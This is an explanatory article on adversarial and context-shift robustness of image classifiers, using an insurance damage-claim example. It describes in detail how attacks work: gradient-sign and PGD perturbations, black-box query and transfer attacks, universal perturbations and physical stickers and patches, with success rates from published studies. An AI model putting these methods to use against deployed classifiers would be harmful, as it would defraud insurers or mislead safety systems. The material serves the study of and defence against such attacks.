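# Robustness of image classifiers to adversarial and context-shifted inputs in decision systems

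## How an image classifier turns a photograph into a decision

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "dented" or "undamaged". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of labelled examples rather than following hand-written rules. Hospitals use them on scans, carmakers on road signs, and insurers on photographs of damaged cars and roofs. A classifier that does well on its developers' test pictures can still fail on pictures that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, or on unaltered pictures from a different camera, place or season than those in the training set. The ability to keep giving right answers in both situations is usually called robustness. It matters most where a label triggers an action, because a wrong label then leads to a wrong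 payment or refusal.

### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a driver sends her insurer a photograph of a dent in her car door. The system in this invented example is simpler than a real one would be, but the order of the steps is typical.

Before the classifier runs, the phone and the insurer's software change the photograph in several ways. The phone's sensor records light, and its software adjusts the colour, smooths out noise and sharpens edges. To save space, the phone stores the result as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail that people hardly notice. The insurer's app may compress the file again. The insurer's software then shrinks the picture to the size the network accepts, commonly 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels loses more than 99% of its pixels, and a scratch 20 pixels wide becomes about one pixel wide. The network receives only an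 array of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Two different phones held side by side in front of the same door would produce different arrays.

The network turns the array into scores by passing it through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, the computer multiplies the inputs by a table of numbers (the weights), adds another set of numbers (the biases) and puts each result through a fixed non-linear function (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025, *A decade of adversarial examples*). The output of one layer is the input of the next. Many image networks also apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so they process a dent at the left edge and a dent at the right edge similarly. The last layer produces one number per class, the class score.

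Say the insurer's classifier has three classes, and the driver's photograph scores 3.0 for "repairable dent", 1.0 for "no damage" and 0.5 for "door needs replacing". A function with the name softmax converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the score of class i. The results here are 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. People usually read them as probabilities, and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, describe the output in those terms, as the distribution of the label given the input "and the training set presented so far". The last part of that description is easy to forget. A photograph of a kitchen floor would also get three numbers that add up to one, since the classifier has no fourth answer available.

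The insurer needs a rule that turns probabilities into actions. Perhaps its system pays automatically when "repairable dent" reaches 0.80, refuses when "no damage" reaches 0.95, and sends everything else to a person. Where to put these thresholds depends on what each kind of mistake costs. With a probability of 0.82, the driver gets her money at once. If the scores had been 2.8, 1.2 and 0.5, the top probability would have been 0.77 and a claims handler would have looked at the photograph, even though the label was the same. So a disturbance that never changes the label can still change what happens to a customer. Accuracy figures don't capture this change because they count only labels.

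### What training and testing establish

Training searches for weights that produce good scores. Developers start with photographs that people have labelled and a loss function, which measures how bad an answer is. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. If the door does have a repairable dent, the loss on the driver's photograph is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2. If the right label were "no damage", the loss would be about 2.2. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. These slopes make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new batches of photographs for many thousands of steps. The same calculus also gives the slope of the loss for each pixel, which many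 attacks use as their starting point. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights, as Trusov and colleagues point out, but developers use it because it works well in practice.

A large network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore hold some labelled photographs back from training and measure the share that the finished network classifies correctly. This share is called the test accuracy, or clean accuracy to stress that nobody has tampered with the images. Much of the research uses public collections instead of an insurer's files. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs from the web, and most researchers use a version with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

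A test accuracy of 95% predicts accuracy on next month's claims only if next month's photographs come from the same distribution as the training and test photographs. A distribution is the pattern of which pictures appear, how often, and with which true labels. Holding back test photographs at random ensures that the training and test sets come from the same distribution, but it doesn't ensure that later photographs will.

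### An adversary, a changed context and a forgery

The condition can fail when somebody chooses the input with the classifier in mind. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) distinguished this from ordinary change, noting that some learning methods cope with data that drift over time but do not account for drift that depends on the classifier itself. Spammers rewrite their messages in response to what the filter blocks, and do so again once the filter has caught up.

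Szegedy and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, and it misread only 1.64% of its test images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, caused no errors on the digits they tried. Distortions computed against that particular network were weaker, with a standard deviation of about 0.058 on average, but made it misread every digit. This was a small network from 2013, but the difference between the effects of random and computed distortions shows why a good test score, even on noisy images, is poor evidence of how a classifier will perform against an adversary.

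The condition can also fail without anyone intending it. Suppose the insurer trained its classifier on photographs of clean cars in brightly lit repair shops, but drivers now send in pictures taken in wet car parks at night. This is called context shift. Nobody is searching for the classifier's weak spots, so the errors are not necessarily the worst possible ones, but they can affect many customers at once, such as everyone with a certain phone or everyone in a snowy district. Fraud investigations will not find these errors because there is no fraud.

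Researchers mostly study adversarial attacks and natural shifts separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as resistance to an adversary and puts natural shifts out of scope. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly leaves flaws that cause failures without an attacker out of its catalogue of attacks. This division is reasonable, but it means that "robust" in a paper or a sales brochure may cover only half of what an insurer would take it to mean.

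Forged pictures are a separate problem. Suppose the driver's door has no dent and the claimant uses an image generator to add one. The classifier labels the picture "repairable dent", as any claims handler would. The label is correct for the picture, but the picture misrepresents the car. An adversarial example, here, is an altered input that people would still label as before, so a claims handler would still see an undamaged door in an adversarial picture of one. Human review can therefore catch an adversarial example and will often catch an error from context shift, but it offers much less protection against a good forgery. A perfectly robust classifier would not help either. The insurer needs evidence from outside the picture's content, such as where the file came from or an inspection of the car.

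Definitions of "adversarial example" vary. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues apply the term to any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an ordinary picture. They also doubt that a sensible attacker would try to fool only the machine. In their example of a checkpoint with a face recognition camera and a guard, patterned glasses that confuse only the camera are a worse choice than a good prosthetic disguise, which also deceives the guard.

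According to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026), people can now doctor photographs and invent paperwork with a few taps, and insurers concede that their defences have not kept pace. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reported that an investigations director at a British loss adjuster is concerned that real footage is now mistaken for fake, which would make honest claimants suffer for other people's forgeries.

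### Stating what an attacker can do

A classifier's robustness can be judged only against a specified attack. A threat model describes the attack in terms of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, give a widely used version. The attacker's goal may be one particular wrong label or any wrong label. A dishonest repair shop, for example, would want "door needs replacing" and would gain nothing from "no damage". The attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features the system measures, the learning algorithm and the trained weights.

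In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all of this. Few real attackers do, but NIST says the main reason to study this case is to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, as any customer with the insurer's app can. Many attacks fall between the two. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker is never totally ignorant. Anyone who attacks a damage classifier knows that it detects damage, was trained on pictures of damage, and takes pixels as input.

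The remaining part of a threat model is how far the attacker may alter the picture. Researchers usually set a perturbation budget, written ε, and measure the alteration with a norm, a rule that boils a long list of changes down to one size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. Take a grey picture of just three pixels, with values 120, 64 and 200, and three ways of altering it:

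| Altered picture | Changes | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123, 60, 200 | +3, −4, 0 | 4 | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| 124, 68, 204 | +4, +4, +4 | 4 | √48 ≈ 6.9 |
| 120, 64, 206 | 0, 0, +6 | 6 | 6 |

Only the alterations in the top two rows are within an ℓ∞ budget of 4, and only those in the top and bottom rows are within an ℓ2 budget of 6. A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify both the norm and the number. The size of the picture also matters, because changing each of the 150,528 values in the driver's photograph by 4 still gives an ℓ∞ norm of 4 but an ℓ2 norm of about 1,550.

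These norms are convenient, and a small enough budget ensures that people see no difference, but they are a poor measure of what people see in general. Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but, for most images, a huge one in any of these norms. Their larger complaint is that the attacks studied are unrealistic. They found much the same rules in more than fifty papers on defences: the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only within a small budget. They could not think of a compelling real case in which an attacker would have to work that way. The driver would not have to, because she chooses what to photograph, from where and in what light, and can retake the picture. Results under a norm budget are best read as a minimum requirement, since a classifier that fails when the attacker has so little freedom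 is unlikely to do better when the attacker has more.

Research on such attackers is older than modern image classifiers and developed around email. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which spammers disguise a message only when doing so is profitable. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly and asked how much an outsider could find out about it. Those filters were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word, and for some years researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would be harder to fool. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, ended that hope by following the gradient of the classifier's score. They made a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7, and they got malicious PDF files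 past both linear and non-linear detectors; the linear ones nearly always failed after five to ten small additions to a file. Szegedy and colleagues arrived at a similar method, also in 2013. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group was trying to understand what image networks had learned, and expected that changing a network's answer would take visible changes to the object or its background. The changes they found were almost invisible, and they named the resulting pictures "adversarial examples".

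## How small pixel changes alter the predicted label

The pictures that Szegedy's group named have a short mathematical definition. Let x be a photograph, written as a list of pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let y be its correct label and f(x) the label that the classifier returns. An attacker adds a change δ, a list of the same length with one number for each pixel value. The result is an adversarial example within the budget ε if

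f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The bars stand for the chosen norm, most often ℓ∞. The condition on the values keeps x + δ a valid image. Researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255, the highest value in an ordinary image file. Under ℓ∞, an ε of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each red, green or blue value by up to four levels.

The formula does not require the change to be invisible, although Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that this is a common misunderstanding. It does assume that y is still the right label after the change. Elsayed and colleagues treat the label that people gave the original as correct, but they concede that the true class of an altered picture is hard to define, since it is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene. The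 assumption is safe enough when the budget is small, because a change of four brightness levels will not turn a picture of an undamaged door into a picture of a dented one.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if it must produce a particular label t, so that f(x + δ) = t. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds even if the classifier only mistakes one breed of dog for another. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, but the reverse does not hold, so success rates for the two are not comparable.

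*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack programs, divides attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack looks for the change that raises the classifier's error most without exceeding the budget ε, and researchers report the share of pictures on which it succeeds. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and researchers report the average or median size. Suppose the smallest successful changes for five pictures are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 9 levels. The median is 2, and the success rate is 60% at a budget of 2 levels and 80% at a budget of 4. Researchers can therefore calculate the success rate at any budget from the list of smallest changes, whereas a single reported success rate applies to only one budget.

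### From a slow search to a single step

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in its targeted, minimum-norm form: find the change r with the smallest ℓ2 norm such that f(x + r) is the chosen label l and the pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is generally too hard. They therefore minimised a compromise,

c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss is small when the network assigns a high probability to l. The constant c determines how heavily the size of the change counts. If c is large, the search returns a tiny change that may not alter the label; if c is small, it returns a change that works but may be larger than necessary. Trying different values of c leads to a small change that still works, although not provably the smallest. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the same recipe with the squared distance between the two pictures in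 place of the plain norm.

This search produced both the earlier results on handwritten digits and a better-known set of photographs. Szegedy and colleagues applied it to AlexNet, the network that had started the boom in image recognition a year before, and made it label every photograph in their published figure an ostrich. They picked the examples at random and did not discard the failures. The average distortion across 64 pictures was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. They also built a car detector on top of a network with about a billion weights and made it miss cars. By contrast, when they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right.

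The search needed many passes through the network for every picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

θ stands for the network's fixed weights, and L is the loss for the correct label y. ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the picture, which gives the slope of the loss for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 for up and −1 for down. Multiplying by ε moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss for y. As Trusov and colleagues explain, a targeted attack instead steps down the slope of the loss for t.

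Under an ℓ∞ budget, the one-step attack ignores how steep each slope is because each pixel value may change by up to ε regardless of the others, and making a smaller change where the slope is gentle would gain nothing. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the matching one-step attack changes each value in proportion to its slope.

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated the method with a photograph of a panda. After a step of ε = 0.007, GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classified it as a gibbon, although the two versions look identical in print. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the step as the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, but Elsayed and colleagues add that it is slightly too small for a standard image file to store. The example therefore shows how a network responds to numbers fed to it directly, and saving the picture in the usual way would have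 disturbed the attack. An attacker who has to upload a file needs to change pixel values by at least one whole level.

The method also worked on whole test sets. Handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white, and they stay readable at ε = 0.25. At that setting, one small network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so at least half of them would have cleared the 0.95 threshold that the insurer in the earlier example sets for an automatic refusal. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 87% at ε = 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues had first rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε is not equivalent to 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale.

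### Why a small aligned change adds up

A classifier without hidden layers shows the effect most clearly. Suppose its score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Adding δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ, where n is the number of pixel values. The attacker chooses δᵢ = +ε wherever the weight is positive and δᵢ = −ε wherever it is negative. Every term then raises the score, and the total increase is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If those absolute values average m, Goodfellow and colleagues note, the score rises by εmn. With m and the per-pixel limit ε held fixed, the increase therefore grows in proportion to n.

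A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528. Let every weight have size 0.001 and let ε be 4/255, or about 0.0157. One pixel value then moves the score by less than 0.00002, and all of them together move it by

150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36.

Now keep every change at 4/255 but choose its direction by tossing a coin. The pushes up and down mostly cancel. The typical size of what remains, measured by its standard deviation, grows only with the square root of n:

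√150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006.

That is about 388 times less. The two changes have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, and both would probably look like faint grain to a person. They differ only in how well their signs match the weights.

The driver's photograph from the earlier example scored 3.0 for "repairable dent", 1.0 for "no damage" and 0.5 for "door needs replacing". If an aligned change added 2.36 to the "no damage" score and left the others alone, the label would change to "no damage", with a score of 3.36. Its probability would be only 0.57, though, so the insurer's system would send the claim to a person instead of refusing it. Raising the probability above 0.95 would take a budget of about 8.5/255. The random change would barely affect the probabilities. The driver would not want her own claim refused, but the same arithmetic applies to a claimant who wants an undamaged door to count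 as dented.

For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method is exact, meaning no other change within the ℓ∞ budget increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, though the added pattern had no visible connection to either digit.

A deep network's gradient acts like the weights in a weighted sum, but only at the original photograph. As the pixels change, the network's non-linear functions respond differently and the slopes change, so a forecast like 2.36 can be too high or too low. Slopes also vary in size from pixel to pixel, values already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, and a change aimed at one class shifts the scores of the others. The figure of 0.001 is invented, and a trained network's slopes could be larger or smaller. Goodfellow and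 colleagues argue that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, but this is one of several competing explanations.

Deep networks fail under pixel changes this small. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) ran a standard set of four attacks on networks trained without any defence. The accuracies below are percentages.

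| Network and pictures | Unaltered | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (10 classes, 32×32 pixels) | 91.7 | 39.2 | 6.5 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (100 classes, 32×32 pixels) | 70.9 | 14.4 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, birds (200 species, 224×224 pixels) | 73.7 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A change of one brightness level made the bird classifier useless, while the CIFAR-10 network still classified two in five pictures correctly. The bird photographs have 49 times as many pixel values, so by the linear argument the bird classifier should lose more accuracy. Image size can't be the whole reason, because the CIFAR-100 pictures are no larger than the CIFAR-10 ones, yet the network also lost more accuracy on them. When classes resemble each other, as bird species do, a smaller change is enough to switch the predicted label.

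### Taking many steps instead of one

Since the slopes change as the picture changes, an attacker does better to take a short step, recalculate the slopes and step again. In its usual form this is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack of the field, and also trained networks on the pictures it produces. The update is

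xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the picture after t steps and α is the step size, usually smaller than ε. The gradient and its sign have the same meaning as before, except that the computer recalculates them at the current picture every time. The symbol Π stands for projection: if a step leaves the set of allowed pictures, the projection returns the nearest picture inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget this just means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

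For example, a pixel value might start at 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 3. If the slope is positive, the first step raises the value to 123. The second step would raise it to 126, but the projection brings it back to 124. If changes to the other pixels have made the slope negative by then, the third step lowers the value to 121. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of PGD that takes one step of size ε from the original picture, so it would move the value directly to 124 and stop.

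PGD is not guaranteed to find the most damaging change. The loss has many separate peaks across possible pictures, and PGD moves toward one near its starting point. Attackers therefore often run it from several random starting pictures within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at different places, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not find much higher losses, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. The evidence came from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, so the result may not hold for other data.

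The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues indicates how much the extra steps help. They scored each attack by how close its changes came to the smallest that any of the attacks had found, with 100% for matching the best on every picture. To compare both families, they had the fixed-budget attacks search for the smallest ε that worked. Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method scored 62.9%, among the five worst results. A simple many-step version scored 94.6%, and a refinement of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries several target classes had the top score, 97.6%. The one-step method also took far less computation, using about 60 passes through the network for each picture in a test that allowed 2,000. No attack reached 100%, so a picture that survives one attack may still have an adversarial version within the same budget.

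### What people notice and what influences them

Whether people notice an adversarial change has to be tested in experiments, and the results vary with the perturbation budget, the attack and the question asked. Adversarial pictures are often described as "unchanged to people", but a norm cannot establish this, as the example of the picture shifted by one pixel showed. Mądry and colleagues call for better measures of perceptual similarity.

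Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 bird pictures, some clean and some altered with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Participants nearly always missed the changes at 1/255, even though these cut the bird classifier's accuracy to 0.15%. They spotted more than half of the changes at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, the budget that much of the research uses. Participants had an advantage over a busy claims handler, because they knew what to look for, had seen sample pictures beforehand and saw each bird in five versions.

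Other experiments at the same budgets gave different figures. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw altered portraits beside the originals and either picked the altered one or called the two identical, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They were right 35% of the time at 4/255 and 60.8% of the time at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people looking at single pictures flagged 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

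The same 2026 work includes a direct test of whether the norm predicts visibility. Ten participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks with the same budget (ε = 16 levels), and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from the most conspicuous attack and about 30% of those from each of the two least conspicuous. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such studies, participants rate each picture on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", because a forced yes or no hides how sure they are.

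People can notice a change to an image without being misled by it. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether changes designed to fool networks can also push people towards the same wrong answer. They computed the changes against ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the human eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 levels, which is enough to see. They showed the altered images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

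Any disturbance of that size might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same changes flipped upside down before being added to the images. The flipped versions altered the predictions of two other networks less than 1.5% of the time. People made more mistakes with the upright versions than with the flipped ones. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but marginal for spiders and snakes. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat or dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attack's target label more often than chance in all three image groups. Without a time limit, people generally still recognised the original object.

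*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) shares several researchers with the 2018 study. Its first experiment also has the same design and numbers of participants, so it hardly counts as an independent replication. It reports a rise in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points over flipped changes. In another version, with cats and dogs and no time limit, 50 people made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Part of the original effect may therefore occur because strong changes cover up details that people need.

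The later experiments used smaller budgets, from 2 to 16 levels, and set no time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two altered versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In the first, the photograph already showed that class, and the networks rated one version more typical of it and the other less typical. The second compared a change aimed at the class with a mirror image of the same change. In the third, the two versions were aimed at different wrong classes, so a participant might have to decide which of two altered photographs of an omelette looked more like a cat.

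In all three experiments, people's choices matched the networks' more often than the 50% expected from guessing, by about 3 to 7 percentage points. The effect grew with the budget but was measurable even at 2 levels. At that budget, people in the experiment with two wrong classes made the choice the attack was designed to produce in 52% of trials. A network not used to make the pictures did so in 85.3% of trials.

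Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in each design. In the first, a change that makes a cat more typical might only sharpen the picture. In the second, the mirrored changes were less conspicuous than the originals, although a further check suggested that people were not choosing by visible distortion. In the third, the omelette question is close to nonsense, so participants may have understood it in different ways. But the third design rules out a general preference for one picture of the pair, because answers about the same pair changed with the question.

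Earlier work on more conspicuous images reached conflicting conclusions. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict the label a machine would give, even for pictures that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* later reported that the agreement was weak, varied between people and pictures, and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answer options. This criticism is a good reason to be cautious about claims that people and networks see alike, but it predates the paired experiments and does not address their designs.

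The more useful finding for human review is that people made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to label single altered pictures, even at 16 levels. However, the objects were easy to tell apart, like a cat and a truck. None of these experiments asked people to decide whether a faint scratch counts as damage. People are less sure about such cases, so small changes to the picture might alter more of their answers.

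## Attacks with limited access, on physical objects and on multimodal models

PGD and similar attacks depend on gradients that only someone with the network's weights can calculate. The driver who photographs her car door has only the app. Published attacks cover several levels of access, which differ mainly in what the classifier returns to the attacker.

| Attacker's access | What goes in | What comes out | Main limit |
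|---|---|---|---|
| Full (white-box) | The picture, its label and the network's weights | The slope of the loss for every pixel value | Outsiders rarely have the weights |
| Scores | Many altered versions of the picture | A probability for each class | The number of submissions; many services hide or round the scores |
| Labels only | Many altered versions of the picture | The predicted label | Usually far more submissions |
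| None (transfer) | One finished picture, made on other models | Nothing that the attacker uses | The picture may not work on the target |

Outsiders can also have full or nearly full access to a classifier. When a company builds its classifier on a published network, outsiders can obtain a closely related model, and often most of the classifier's weights.

### From probabilities to no feedback at all

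An attacker who sees the classifier's probabilities can estimate its gradients by comparing the scores of slightly different pictures. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this against an ImageNet classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. The classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen for 99.2% of pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries per picture. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020) tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without estimating gradients. At the same budget, it fooled one standard ImageNet network on every test picture after 73 queries on average. It needed fewer queries partly because any wrong label counted, not just a chosen one.

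When a model returns only labels, the attacker learns nothing until the label changes. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Brendel, Rauber and Bethge therefore started from a picture that the model already mislabelled and moved it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Ilyas and colleagues also tested a label-only attack, which produced the chosen label for 90% of pictures, but the median number of submissions rose to about 2.7 million. Later methods need far fewer submissions, though still many.

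The driver most closely resembles the label-only attacker. She learns only whether the insurer paid, refused or passed her claim to a person, and she must file a claim for each attempt, which no customer can do thousands of times for one door. An app that gives an instant damage estimate before anyone files a claim would let her make more attempts, and would help her even more if it displayed a percentage.

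Transfer attacks need no feedback from the network they target. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that pictures made to fool one network often fool another with a different design or different training pictures. The reasons are disputed. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that altered ImageNet pictures often caused some error on a second network but hardly ever the particular error the attacker had chosen. Making the pictures against several networks at once produced the chosen error considerably more often.

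An attacker can also build the stand-in from the target's outputs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) sent pictures to a commercial online service, trained an imitation on the labels it returned, and altered pictures to fool the imitation. The service mislabelled 84% of the altered pictures. The pictures were of handwritten digits, and a digit classifier is much easier to imitate than a classifier of car photographs.

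Some adversarial changes work across pictures as well as across networks. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes single patterns that altered each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels and changed the predicted label of roughly 78% to 94% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. A pattern made for one network changed more than half of the labels on each of the others. These rates count any change of label, including occasional changes from a wrong label to the right one. An attacker can reuse such a pattern without computing a new one for each picture, but an insurer that finds the same faint pattern in two unrelated claims has good evidence of tampering.

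### Glasses, road signs and a printed turtle

All of these attackers control the image file. An attacker who can alter only the physical object has a harder task, because the change must survive printing, lighting, distance and the camera. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups showed that such attacks could fool the networks of the time, usually when the attacker had full access to the network.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned spectacle frames to defeat face recognition. Three of the researchers wore them in front of a camera, indoors and away from extreme lighting. The systems could recognise either 10 or 143 people. The wearers escaped recognition in at least 80% of photographs in every test. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable, with success rates from about 16% to 100% depending on the wearer, the target and the system.

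In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every stationary photograph, taken from several angles and at distances up to 40 feet. It made the same error in 84.8% of the video frames they checked from a car approaching at up to about 20 mph. The network only labeled the sign, and such a classifier is easier to disrupt than a driving system that must also find the sign and follow it over many frames.

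*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem that an ordinary adversarial picture often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye and colleagues searched for a surface pattern that worked on average over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. A standard ImageNet classifier classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16 and as a turtle in 2. The attack was less effective on a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, succeeding in 59 of 100 photographs.

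An attacker can fool a classifier without changing the object itself. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) placed a printed sticker on a table beside a banana, and the classifier's prediction changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. The sticker is plainly visible, so the attack exceeds any small ℓ∞ budget, but people would still say the picture shows a banana.

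These experiments show that physical attacks can work under the conditions tested, but they provide little evidence of how often one would work on a current system when the photograph comes from an unknown phone and an insurer's app has compressed and shrunk it.

Rotating and shifting a picture may be enough to fool a classifier, without adding a pattern. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. They tried 775 combinations on each picture and counted it as correct only if the classifier got all of them right. Accuracy fell from about 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. With one random rotation and shift per picture, accuracy was about 61% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on ImageNet, so much of the drop came from choosing the worst combination.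 Trying the combinations also worked better than a gradient-based search, which tended to get stuck. A claimant who retakes a photograph at several tilts is doing a small version of this search, perhaps unintentionally.

### How a multimodal model does a classifier's work

Insurers can now get a damage label without training a classifier. They can send a photograph to a multimodal model, which takes images and text and answers in text, and ask it to reply with "repairable dent", "no damage" or "door needs replacing". Their software treats the reply as a label. To change the classes, they rewrite the prompt instead of retraining a network. However, because the reply is only text, an insurer may lose the class probabilities that its payment thresholds depended on.

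*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a multimodal model as three parts in sequence. An image encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. Many encoders are versions of CLIP, a published model trained on pictures with captions so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. CLIP can also classify pictures by itself. It compares the picture's numbers with those for phrases such as "a photo of a dented door" and "a photo of an undamaged door", and the closest phrase becomes the label.

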